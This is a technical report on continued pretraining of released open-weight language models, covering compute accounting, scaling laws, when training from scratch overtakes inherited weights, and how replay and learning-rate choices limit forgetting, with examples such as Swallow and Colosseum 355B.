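# Continued pretraining of released open-weight models by well-resourced labs and state-linked groups

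## What continued pretraining of released weights is

Continued pretraining means training an existing language model further on large amounts of raw text. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training, anyone with enough computing power can continue training it. In 2023 researchers at the Tokyo Institute of Technology and AIST, a Japanese national institute, downloaded Llama 2, a family of mostly English models from the American company Meta, and trained it on about 100 billion more tokens (words and pieces of words), nine-tenths of them Japanese. Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, reported that the largest resulting model, Swallow 70B, averaged 55.3 on a set of Japanese tests, compared with 48.3 for Llama 2 70B, but scored 2.3 points lower on the English tests.

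The smaller Swallow models also scored 8.4 to 17.4 points higher than Japanese models of the same size that other groups had trained from scratch. Those groups used different data and budgets, so the gap suggests that the inherited weights helped but doesn't measure by how much.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2's vocabulary covered Japanese poorly, so the single character for "cat" took three tokens, none of which meant anything alone. The Swallow team added 11,176 Japanese entries, which cut the number of tokens needed for the same Japanese text by 56.2%. A model's parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers it uses to predict the next token from the previous ones. Llama 2 came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

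Pretraining trains a model to predict the next token throughout a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. The loss measures the model's error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the true next token, averaged over the text. For a single token, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6.

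Continued pretraining keeps this objective and changes only the starting point and, usually, the text. In *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, Yıldız, Punia and colleagues (2024) measured its effect with perplexity, which is the number e raised to the power of the loss and is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for the next token. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, on one subject area after another and tested it on each subject right after training on it. Average perplexity fell from 17.4 to 12.3.

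Loss is a convenient measure because it needs no exam questions and predicts exam results fairly well. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's Llama Team (2024) pretrained small models with at most 10²² arithmetic operations each and related that compute to the probability the models gave to correct answers on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. With help from older Llama 2 models, the team then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that probability to the share of questions answered correctly. The resulting forecast for a model trained with almost 4,000 times as much compute was only slightly too low. In language adaptation, however, a team that changes the vocabulary, as the Swallow team did, can't compare loss before and after the change, because loss is an average per token. It has to compare test scores instead.

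### Counting compute

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and estimate it with a short rule:

C = 6ND

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues explained the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Making a prediction takes two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or four.

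For Swallow 70B, the rule gives 6 × 70 billion parameters × 100 billion tokens, or 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. The Llama Team reports that Llama 2 was pretrained on 1.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the 70B model, eighteen times as much. At the speed the team later reported for its Nvidia H100 chips (400 trillion operations per second each), a thousand chips would need a little over a day for Swallow's Japanese training run and about three weeks for Llama 2's pretraining. The rule also reproduces Meta's published figure for the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from its 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens.

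The estimate is approximate, and researchers differ on which parameters to count in N. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers, while later work counted all parameters (*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, 2024). In *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024), Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA trained a 15-billion-parameter model further. For that model, including the embedding parameters or not changes the estimate by about a fifth.

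All the models so far are dense, meaning they use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has several parallel blocks (experts) in its layers, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token, so N in the rule counts only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists a model called Trinity Large that has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thirtieth of what a dense model of the same total size would have needed, although the machines must still hold all 400 billion parameters in memory.

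A group that continues pretraining from released weights inherits the model's architecture along with its weights. *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) describes a later round of the Swallow team's models, which started from two models released by the Chinese company Alibaba. One is a dense model with 32 billion parameters, and the other is a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active per token. One pass over the team's 200-billion-token corpus takes about 3.8 × 10²² FLOP for the dense model and about a tenth of that for the mixture of experts.

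### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from compute, model size or the amount of text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is the lowest loss that more compute can approach and α sets how fast the loss approaches it. Kaplan and colleagues, whose formula had no floor, found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and separated the effects of size and text with the formula L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is the loss due to the unpredictability of language itself, A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to limited training text. They concluded that size and tokens should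 grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into size. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as Gopher, an existing 280-billion-parameter model, and Chinchilla clearly outperformed it.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb for minimizing loss with a fixed amount of training compute, but developers of small models now deliberately go far beyond it. They do so because the result is a small model that is cheap to run, according to *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*. *UberWeb* lists Alibaba's Qwen3-8B at 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter, and 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than twice the compute used to train Llama 2 70B, a model about nine times the size. The Swallow team trained the base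 version of Qwen3-8B on another 200 billion tokens, which added less than 0.6% to the compute already used to train it.

Scaling laws should be used cautiously to predict the results of continued pretraining, because they were fitted to models that started from random weights and trained on one mixture of text. A run that starts from published weights and switches to Japanese text doesn't follow the fitted curve, and its results can only be determined by experiment.

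### How it differs from lighter fine-tuning

Most people who modify a released model do something much smaller than continued pretraining. Instruction tuning trains the model on questions with good answers. Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers and rewards the successful ones. Low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA, can serve any of these purposes with fewer resources. It freezes the published weight matrix and trains only a correction to it, the product of two narrow matrices. The token counts below come from Parmar and colleagues and from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), which compared the methods on Llama 2 7B.

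| Method | Training material | Weights updated | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Raw text, 20 billion to 1 trillion tokens | Usually all | Knowledge of a field or language |
| Instruction tuning | Questions with answers, 73 to 103 million tokens, often in several passes | All, or a low-rank correction | Answering in the desired form, solving familiar kinds of task |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts at problems, with a reward for success | All, or a low-rank correction | Harder multi-step problems |
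| Low-rank fine-tuning | Any of the above | Often under 1% | Smaller changes, less forgetting |

Biderman and colleagues found that low-rank training works much less well on raw text. They trained on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and measured the share of 164 programming problems that the model solved. Updating all weights brought the score to 0.218 after 4 billion tokens and 0.263 after 20 billion, while the best low-rank run needed the full 20 billion to reach 0.224. With instruction data, the difference vanished at the highest rank they tried (0.498 against 0.497). The changes that full training made to the weights had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than common LoRA settings allow, which would explain part of the gap. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* also attributes the shortfall to capacity, because a dataset of pretraining size holds more than the low-rank update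 can store, while a typical post-training dataset fits.

A jump in a benchmark score is weak evidence that someone has done continued pretraining. In the same results, instruction tuning on 73 million tokens, repeated over several passes, brought the model's score to nearly 0.5, while 20 billion tokens of raw code brought it to about half that. Biderman and colleagues expected this because the instruction examples look like the test problems. A model can therefore gain many points from very little training without learning much new about programming.

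The Swallow team's work on Qwen3 shows more clearly what each method adds, because the team tested the 8-billion-parameter model after every stage. Scores on knowledge about Japan and on translation rose during continued pretraining and hardly changed afterward. Instruction tuning mainly improved scores on university-level exam questions, science and mathematics. Reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, yet it also raised scores on hard science questions and programming. The effects of the stages are not fully separated, because the team had mixed worked reasoning examples into the continued-pretraining corpus, and that stage alone improved mathematics and code.

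### Who does it, and why a release is permanent

Continued pretraining needs a computing cluster and a large cleaned corpus, which most hobbyists lack but many institutions have. National programmes are the best documented users. Japanese ministries and agencies fund the Swallow project, which runs on a national supercomputer. According to AIST, the project has built on a series of foreign models, starting with Llama 2 in December 2023. It went on to use models from the French company Mistral, later versions of Llama and Google's Gemma 2, and in February 2026 it used Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Each release gave the project a new starting point that it did not have to train itself. Companies also do continued pretraining. The Swallow team mentions that the Japanese firm ABEJA trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 billion tokens. State-linked research bodies and armed forces can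 download the same weights, but what they do with them is harder to establish because nothing obliges them to publish.

A developer cannot recall weights it has released. Deleting the original download does not affect copies that others have already made, and a model running on its owner's machines sends no information back to the developer. The Swallow team advertises this privacy, noting that organisations can run its models on their own premises without fear of leaking information. A developer can enforce its licence only against those a court can reach. Even if it publishes a safer successor or stops publishing models, people can keep using the old version and any models derived from it.

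Which version the developer released also matters. Meta released both pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3. During post-training, it adds the safety measures that shape the model's behaviour, though it also filters some harmful websites out of the pretraining text. A group that starts from the pretrained version doesn't have to remove the post-training measures. OpenAI released GPT-OSS only in post-trained form, but *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) describes how the Swallow team still continued pretraining it on 400 billion tokens.

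The value of released weights to a capable actor is better measured by the head start they give than by the compute used to train them. Most of the 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Llama 2 70B went into English text, for example, and a team training a Japanese model from scratch would have chosen a different mixture. The head start is the compute a from-scratch run would have needed to reach the same performance, minus the compute the later actor actually used. There is reason to think it disappears when the later actor has enough compute. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss, where D is the number of training tokens and N is the number of parameters, more tokens shrink B/D^β, but A/N^α shrinks only if the actor also makes the model larger. At some point, the actor should therefore do better by training a new, larger model. The central question about continued pretraining of released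 weights is how large the head start is and at what compute budget it disappears.

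## How to measure the head start a release gives

The head start can't be measured from the published model alone, because it depends on a comparison with a training run from random weights that would have reached the same performance, and that run usually doesn't take place. Researchers instead use three measures. The ratio of inherited to added compute compares the compute the original developer used to train the weights with the compute the later actor adds. The gap at equal added budget is the difference in performance between the continued model and a from-scratch model that the later actor trains on the same number of tokens. The crossover point is the budget at which that gap closes and beyond which the from-scratch model performs better.

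Suppose a developer trained a model of N parameters on D₀ tokens, and a later actor adds D tokens without changing the model's size. Write L_c(D) for the loss of the continued model, and L_s(D) for the loss of a same-size model trained from scratch on D tokens of the same text. Then:

- ratio = D₀ / D
- gap = L_s(D) − L_c(D)
- crossover = the value of D at which L_s(D) = L_c(D)

The head start is calculated from the same two loss curves. If the from-scratch model needs M tokens to match L_c(D), the head start is 6N(M − D) FLOP. It is positive below the crossover, zero at the crossover and negative above it. The ratio doesn't depend on loss, so it can stay high while the head start disappears.

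### Inherited and added compute

Pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, close to the 15.6 trillion that Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A later actor that continues pretraining it on another 100 billion tokens uses 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/150 as much.

The ratio of the developer's pretraining tokens to the later actor's added tokens measures the head start only if the actor would otherwise have had to repeat the developer's whole run. An actor that wants a good Japanese model, for example, would not have to. The Swallow team added 100 billion tokens to Llama 2 70B. Meta put that model's pretraining at 2 trillion tokens in its Llama 2 paper and at 1.8 trillion in the later Llama 3 paper, so the ratio was about 20 to 1. Adding the same 100 billion tokens to a model pretrained on 15 trillion would raise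 the ratio to 150 to 1, although the later actor would do the same work. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, the extra pretraining would lower the model's loss on general text by about 10%, which is useful but far less than the rise in the ratio suggests.

High ratios are also now normal, because developers train even small models for a very long time. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (Seto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) puts the training runs of Llama 3, Qwen and similar families at 4 to 30 trillion tokens, including models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. Adding 100 billion tokens to such a model gives a ratio between 40 and 300, whether or not the base knows anything useful for the purpose.

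The benefit of pretraining, unlike the ratio, has a ceiling. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) calls this ceiling the transfer gap, which is roughly the most that pretraining on one kind of data could improve performance on another, even with unlimited pretraining data. Past a certain point, training a base model for longer raises the ratio for everyone downstream but gives them almost no further benefit.

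The ratio is still useful, but only as an upper limit on the compute that a later actor could have avoided by not repeating the developer's run exactly. It cannot show how much of that compute the actor would have needed.

### The crossover in ATLAS

Measuring the head start requires matched training runs at several budgets, with one set starting from released or shared weights and the other from random weights. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *ATLAS* as part of 774 training runs, with models from about 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained on text from MADLAD-400, a collection of web pages in more than 400 languages.

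Longpre and colleagues first trained multilingual base models of different sizes on 1 trillion tokens each. (The main text has "1B" in one place, but the appendix twice gives 1 trillion, and at the batch size used for the 2-billion-parameter models, a billion tokens would not cover the warm-up phase of training.) English made up 5% of the tokens, about fifty other languages made up 1.42% each, and the remaining languages had smaller shares. The researchers then continued training these base models on one language at a time and, for comparison, trained models of the same size on the same language from random weights. They call the continued runs "finetuning", but the runs used tens or hundreds of billions of tokens of raw text, so they are continued pretraining in this report's sense. For twelve languages, they did continued runs at seven model sizes, from 9 million to 8.45 billion parameters.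 For the other evaluation languages, they did them only at 2 billion.

The researchers measured loss on held-out text in each language, using a version designed to be insensitive to vocabulary.

For models with 2 billion parameters, Longpre and colleagues compared the loss curves of continued pretraining and training from scratch in eight languages. The continued model was ahead at first in all eight, but the from-scratch model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. They advise continuing from a multilingual checkpoint below 144 billion tokens and training from scratch above 283 billion. Between those figures, the better choice depends on the language. They said they had no clear hypothesis for why the languages differed. English is especially puzzling, because English models trained from scratch improved the fastest although the base model had seen more English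 than any other language.

In these runs, the ratio and the crossover give different measures of the head start. Training the base model on 1 trillion tokens took 6 × 2 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. At the crossover, the later actor has added 1.7 to 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The inherited compute is still 3.5 to 7 times the added compute, but the head start, measured by loss in that language, is already zero.

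One weakness of the comparison is that it holds model size fixed, while an actor with its own budget can choose the size as well. Under Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the compute of the 283-billion-token run would be better spent on a model of about 5 billion parameters, and the true crossover would come earlier. Longpre and colleagues' results give little support for this, however. In their fitted law for English, the best use of a fixed budget is roughly 150 tokens per parameter, and a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 283 billion tokens is already close to that.

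### What a gap in loss is worth

The gap at equal added budget is the most direct of the measures, but its unit is loss, and a given amount of loss is worth very different amounts of compute at different budgets. The English law in ATLAS shows how much:

L = 0.67 + e^6.18 / N^0.41 + e^8.25 / D^0.41

Suppose a continued model leads a from-scratch model by 0.03. If both have trained on 1 billion tokens, the from-scratch model needs about 0.1 billion more to close the gap. If both have trained on 100 billion tokens, it needs about 104 billion more, a thousand times as many. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the lead equals about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in the first case and 1.2 × 10²¹ in the second. The head start in FLOP can therefore keep growing for a while even as the gap shrinks with a larger budget.

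*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) is an early study of this kind of conversion. It measured the benefit of pretraining as effective data transferred, which is the head start counted in tokens of the target text instead of FLOP. According to *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, its main result was that this quantity follows a power law in the number of parameters and the amount of fine-tuning data. A power law of this kind is always positive, so on its own it can describe a head start that grows slowly but not one that ends. The 2021 paper treated possible harm from pretraining separately, under the name ossification. It also found that fine-tuning is usually compute-efficient if one ignores the pretraining compute, and someone who downloads published weights can ignore it because someone else did the pretraining.

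A single gap, even after conversion, applies only to the budget at which it was measured. Extending it to a budget ten times larger requires knowing the slopes of both the continued-training and from-scratch curves, and most groups that continue training a released model never do the from-scratch runs.

### The crossover formula

Longpre and colleagues derived a rule from their crossovers for the compute budget C at which a from-scratch model of N parameters overtakes the continued one. The rule is 1,113,708 × N^1.65 in the main text but 10,283,128 × N^1.65 in the caption of the corresponding figure. The main text also puts log(C) on the left-hand side, where only C makes sense. Dividing C by 6N converts the budget to tokens, so each version can be checked against the measured range.

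| Parameters | Crossover with the coefficient in the text | Crossover with the coefficient in the caption | Evidence at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 206 billion tokens | 1.9 trillion tokens | Measured at 144 to 283 billion |
| 8.45 billion | 526 billion tokens | 4.9 trillion tokens | Largest model in the continued runs |
| 70 billion | 2.1 trillion tokens | 19 trillion tokens | None |

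Only the coefficient in the text is worth using, because it falls within the measured range and the one in the caption is about nine times too high.

Because C grows as N^1.65, the crossover in tokens grows as N^0.65. Increasing the model's size 35-fold, from 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, therefore raises the crossover about tenfold, from 206 billion to 2.1 trillion tokens. For the example model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the crossover would come at 8.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about a seventh of the inherited compute.

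The figure for a 70-billion-parameter model is a long extrapolation. The model is more than eight times the size of the largest one that Longpre and colleagues continued, and its crossover budget is about 33 times the one the formula gives for that smaller model. The formula also doesn't account for how long the base model was trained or on what data. It assumes a base trained on 1 trillion tokens spread over 420 languages, and Longpre and colleagues note that a different mixture or a shorter pretraining run would move the crossover. The formula gives the same answer for Llama 2 70B and for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, even though their ratios differ by a factor of more than seven.

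With those reservations, the formula fits the national-language projects reasonably well. It puts the crossover at about 470 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.1 trillion for a 70-billion-parameter one. The Swallow team used 100 billion tokens, well below both figures, and its smaller models beat same-size Japanese models that others had trained from scratch. But Llama 2's training text was mostly English, so the agreement may be partly luck.

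Even an exact crossover does not show how large the head start is at smaller budgets. Two base models could both have a crossover at 200 billion tokens, but at a budget of 20 billion, one might save the later actor 100 billion tokens and the other 10 billion. That difference matters more than the crossover to an actor that can train on only 20 billion tokens.

### Why a large ratio can go with an early crossover

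Most of the compute used to train a multilingual base model goes to languages other than the target. A typical language made up 1.42% of the ATLAS base models' 1 trillion training tokens, or about 14 billion. At the crossover, the from-scratch model has seen 144 to 283 billion tokens of that language, so the base model had seen only 5 to 10% as many. Any other benefit from the base model had to be transfer from the 986 billion tokens in other languages.

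Text in other languages does help, but it counts for less than text in the target language. The ATLAS scaling law measures training data as the amount of text in the target language plus a weighted sum of the text in other languages, with the weights fitted to the training runs. This gave an R² of 0.98 on multilingual runs (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.70 when the other languages were left out. How much the other text helps depends on the language pair. The researchers trained 2-billion-parameter models on equal parts of two languages and counted how many tokens they needed to match a model trained on 42 billion tokens of one of them. On their scale, zero means that the second language contributed nothing and the mixed model needed exactly twice the tokens. Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23 and other pairs averaged −0.39, so on average the second language slowed learning in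 the first. However, closely related pairs such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, and the slowdown was smaller in larger models.

Small models also have limited capacity. Longpre and colleagues found that loss in each language rises as a model covers more languages, and that this penalty is smaller in larger models. A 2-billion-parameter base trained on 420 languages has used much of its capacity on languages the later actor doesn't want, whereas a model trained from scratch can use all of it for one language. This would also explain why the crossover comes later for larger models, although Longpre and colleagues do not make that argument.

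Seto and colleagues, at Apple, tested the effect of capacity directly with a toy task. They trained a 12.9-million-parameter model to memorise invented phone books, each with 80,000 names and numbers. They first trained the model on two books together, then made two copies and trained each on one book. When the books were identical, more joint training was always better. When the books shared half their entries or none, and training time was short, accuracy peaked when joint training took 20 to 40% of the budget and fell beyond that, because a single model could not hold both books.

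They found something similar with real text. They sorted a web corpus into 16 subject areas, pretrained one model on all of it, made 16 copies and continued training each copy on its own area. Unlike most research on continued pretraining, they counted general pretraining and specialised training against the same budget. General pretraining should take a smaller share as the total budget grows. Ordinary pretraining on the whole mixture needed up to 50 times as much data to match the best split between the two. An actor that downloads weights doesn't have to do the general pretraining but cannot choose how much of it the model received. By this reasoning, most of a 15-trillion-token run adds little for an actor with one narrow purpose.

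Long pretraining may also make a model harder to retrain. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, trained base models on general web text for different lengths of time, then continued each on code or mathematics, in over 450 runs altogether. They found that a better-trained base starts the second stage with a lower loss but improves more slowly afterwards. The formula that fits best is:

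L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of tokens in the first and second stages. The term α₃ log D₁ reduces the return on second-stage tokens as the base model's training gets longer. Without it, the errors of the fit were about a third larger for code and almost twice as large for mathematics. In Liew and Kato's plots, the loss curves of short-trained and long-trained bases approach each other as the second stage goes on. Taken literally, the formula also implies that the curves cross, because more pretraining of the base model makes the final model worse when log D₂ is greater than α₁/α₃. They warn that the formula has limits at extremely large token counts, so the crossing is better read as a sign that the advantage of longer pretraining shrinks than as a prediction that it reverses. Earlier work with a similar formula covered mixture-of-experts models built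 from dense ones.

The formulas differ on whether a model trained from scratch can ever overtake one that continues from released weights. Seto and colleagues required theirs to give the same final loss after unlimited specialised training, whatever came before. In their formula, general pretraining always helps a little, so the continued model's lead shrinks towards zero but never reverses. Liew and Kato's formula allows the from-scratch model to overtake. The ATLAS runs had enough second-stage text for this to happen, and it did in all eight languages. This is the strongest evidence that released weights can become a handicap, but it comes from one type of base model and from plotted curves at one size.

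### What loss in one language leaves out

All of these crossovers concern loss on a single kind of text, but a later actor usually wants more than that. A Japanese company that continues training an American model typically wants good Japanese as well as the English, mathematics and programming that the base already has. The from-scratch model in ATLAS lacks those other abilities, so for a fair comparison the actor would have to train its own model on them too, which is expensive. Longpre and colleagues estimate that serving r times as many languages without losing quality in any of them takes r^0.97 times the compute, so four times as many take 3.8 times as much. If the actor counts every ability of the base that it means to keep, the crossover moves far beyond 144 to 283 billion tokens. How far depends on how many of those abilities survive the further training, since continued training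 in one language can raise the loss in others.

Loss can also mislead about the one task the actor cares about. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters on web text in one or two languages, then trained them further to translate from English into German, French or Romanian. When the pretraining text covered both languages of a translation task, more pretraining improved both the loss and the translations. When it covered only English and there were fairly few translation examples, more pretraining kept lowering the loss while translation scores fluctuated or even fell. A researcher looking only at loss would have concluded that the English text was worth adding. When there were already many translation examples, pretraining improved translation little or not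 at all, which loss would not have revealed.

An actor also needs enough text to reach the crossover. For simplicity, Longpre and colleagues left repeated data out of their crossover formula, although elsewhere in the paper they found that each further pass over the same text helps less than the one before. MADLAD-400 has 2.8 trillion tokens of English, 705 billion of Russian, 363 billion of French, 125 billion of Chinese, 7.9 billion of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili. A from-scratch model with 2 billion parameters could reach the crossover range in Russian or French without repeating text. In Chinese it would have to repeat some, and in Hindi it would need between 18 and 36 passes over the text. At 70 billion parameters, the extrapolated crossover is 2.1 trillion tokens, and only English has that much in this collection. In the other languages, an actor would run out of new text long before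 the released weights stopped being the better starting point.

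## What long further training adds and what it erases

If an actor wants to add a new ability to a released model and keep the old ones, its head start depends on how much of the old ability survives the further training. This depends on choices the actor makes before and during the run. Domyn, an Italian company formerly called iGenius, made these choices when it trained an existing model on about 2 trillion more tokens to produce Colosseum 355B, a 355-billion-parameter model for banks, public administration and other regulated users.

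### The steps of a run

The actor first chooses a base model. NVIDIA's *Continued Pretraining of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Sovereign AI and Regulated Industries* describes Domyn's only as a "state-of-the-art foundation model" that could read 4,096 tokens at a time. It was probably Nemotron-4-340B, which NVIDIA trained between December 2023 and May 2024 and released under a licence that allows commercial derivatives. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Base* lists the same 4,096-token limit and 9 trillion tokens of pretraining, the same amount that iGenius' *colosseum_355b_instruct_16k* lists for Colosseum's base.

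New vocabulary entries, like the Japanese ones the Swallow team added to Llama 2, start with no pretraining, so developers avoid adding them if they can. According to Domyn (2026), Colosseum's vocabulary has 256,000 entries covering many languages, and the company mentions no additions.

The actor then chooses the mixture of training text. Domyn kept the shares of code and of each language close to those in the original mixture and added specialist text on finance and reasoning. A sharp change in the mixture can make training unstable or cause forgetting, the loss of abilities the base model had. Groups whose new text differs a lot from the original usually also mix in text like the original pretraining data, a practice called replay.

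The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it over a short warm-up and then lower it gradually, so training ends at a low rate. Domyn kept its rate between 0.00001 and 0.000005.

Before the main run, Domyn tried different ways of spreading the model across its chips, which raised the usable share of the chips' theoretical speed from 25% to 40%. It tested other settings on an 8-billion-parameter model that fits on two chips, whereas Colosseum needs 80 just to load. The team then trained the base at its original size, added layers, raised the context limit to 16,384 tokens and finally switched to 8-bit arithmetic, which made each step 1.15 times faster. When the loss showed early signs of diverging in 8-bit, the team lowered the learning rate. Colosseum's checkpoints, the saved copies used to resume after a failure and compare versions,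 took up about 5 terabytes, and loading one could take 20 minutes.

The final step is to test both the model's old and new abilities. Domyn relied mainly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which is a reasonable check on general knowledge but a poor measure of what the model learned from the financial text.

Adding 2 trillion tokens to a model of this size takes about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed the Llama Team reported for H100s, Domyn's 2,880 chips would need about 43 days, which fits NVIDIA's statement that the run finished within two months. If the base was Nemotron, its pretraining took about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take the same chips another six months.

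The published token counts differ. NVIDIA gives 8 trillion tokens for the base and about 2.5 trillion added, iGenius gives 9 and 2, and Domyn gives 11 and 2. NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron on 8 trillion tokens and then continued for another 1 trillion, which would explain why iGenius gives 9 trillion for the base. Domyn's 11 trillion probably includes the 2 trillion added.

### Why models forget, and what replay does

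Continued pretraining lowers the loss on the current training text, but that objective does not protect what the model learned earlier. Many abilities depend on the same parameters, so a change that improves the model's German can damage its knowledge of the world.

In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues set out the recipe that later work has mostly refined. They pretrained a 405-million-parameter model on the Pile, a large and mostly English collection, then continued on either a second English collection or German text. For comparison, they trained models from scratch on the old and new text together. During continued training, they replayed some text from the Pile within a fixed token budget, so each replayed token displaced a new one. With 5% replay for the second English collection and 25% for German,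 and with a learning rate that rose and fell again, the continued models matched the from-scratch models on final loss and average benchmark scores. The English result also held at 10 billion parameters.

The researchers used their own models, but the comparison is directly relevant to the value of a release. To match the continued model on both kinds of text, the from-scratch model had to train on both collections, so continuing from an existing model saved all the compute spent on the first one. For the 10-billion-parameter model, which had trained on 300 billion tokens, that is about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. This doesn't contradict the crossovers in ATLAS, which consider only one language.

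Work on newer models confirms that replay helps and shows how much these models forget without it. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining other companies' released models on German or legal text. They measured forgetting by the rise in loss on general text and the drop in multiple-choice test scores. The table gives their results for German.

| Released model | Replay share | Loss on German | Rise in general loss | Drop in test scores |
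|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 points |
| Nemotron-30B | None | 1.812 | 0.437 | 5.0 points |
| Nemotron-30B | 32% | 1.818 | 0.130 | 2.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | None | 1.777 | 0.483 | 9.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 32% | 1.753 | 0.027 | 4.4 points |

A 0.419 rise in loss raises perplexity by about half, which is a serious decline in general ability. Replay removed most of that decline while barely reducing German performance, and the 35-billion-parameter model learned German better with replay than without. Ibrahim and colleagues had expected larger models to forget less. Without replay, the two Qwen models give little support for that, since the larger one declined slightly more on general text and slightly less on the tests. With replay, size may still help. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual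 Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models trained with replay and a gradient-alignment method called Reptile adapted best to French and German without losing earlier knowledge.

Alibaba has not published the data it used for Qwen3.5, so outside actors can't replay it as Alibaba could. Thede and colleagues replayed NVIDIA's pretraining data instead. For the 9-billion-parameter model, this removed 95% of the rise in general loss but only 64% of the drop in test scores. They think the substitute text matches the tested abilities less well than Qwen's own data would.

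There is no agreed replay share. Ibrahim and colleagues advise trying several on a small budget, because the differences show up very early in training. Thede and colleagues' method avoids fixing a share. It scores each piece of new text by how much worse the current model predicts it than a copy already specialised in the new field, and each piece of old text by how much worse the current model predicts it than the original base did. The model trains on the highest-scoring half. Replay's share of training starts at zero, because the model hasn't forgotten anything yet, and rises to between 19 and 32% by the end. Forgetting was uneven. When the researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model on German, the method replayed the most vulnerable web text at up to 2.1 times its share of the pool and mathematics textbooks at less than theirs. When they trained the same model on legal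 text, its general loss rose by 0.071 with this method and by 0.125 with a fixed 10% replay share, and it learned the new material equally well.

The method needs a specialised copy of the model, which requires first doing the run once without replay. That first run can use a smaller model. Thede and colleagues chose the training text with a 4-billion-parameter model and used the same selection to train the 35-billion-parameter one, with results about as good as those from 32% fixed replay.

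### How high to set the learning rate

A released model has usually finished training at a low learning rate. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a model adapted poorly when training continued at that rate. They recommended raising the rate to near its original maximum, then lowering it again, and noted that a higher peak helps the model learn the new text but also makes it forget more.

Parmar and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They continued training NVIDIA's own 15-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained on 8 trillion tokens, mostly on the same sources as before. The best schedule started at the low learning rate where pretraining had ended and fell to a hundredth of it. Warming up again or starting higher reduced accuracy. The two results are consistent if the right rate depends on how unfamiliar the new text is, since Ibrahim and colleagues were teaching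 their model German, a new language, while Parmar and colleagues were refining abilities NVIDIA's model already had. Domyn also kept its data mixture close to the original and used a low learning rate.

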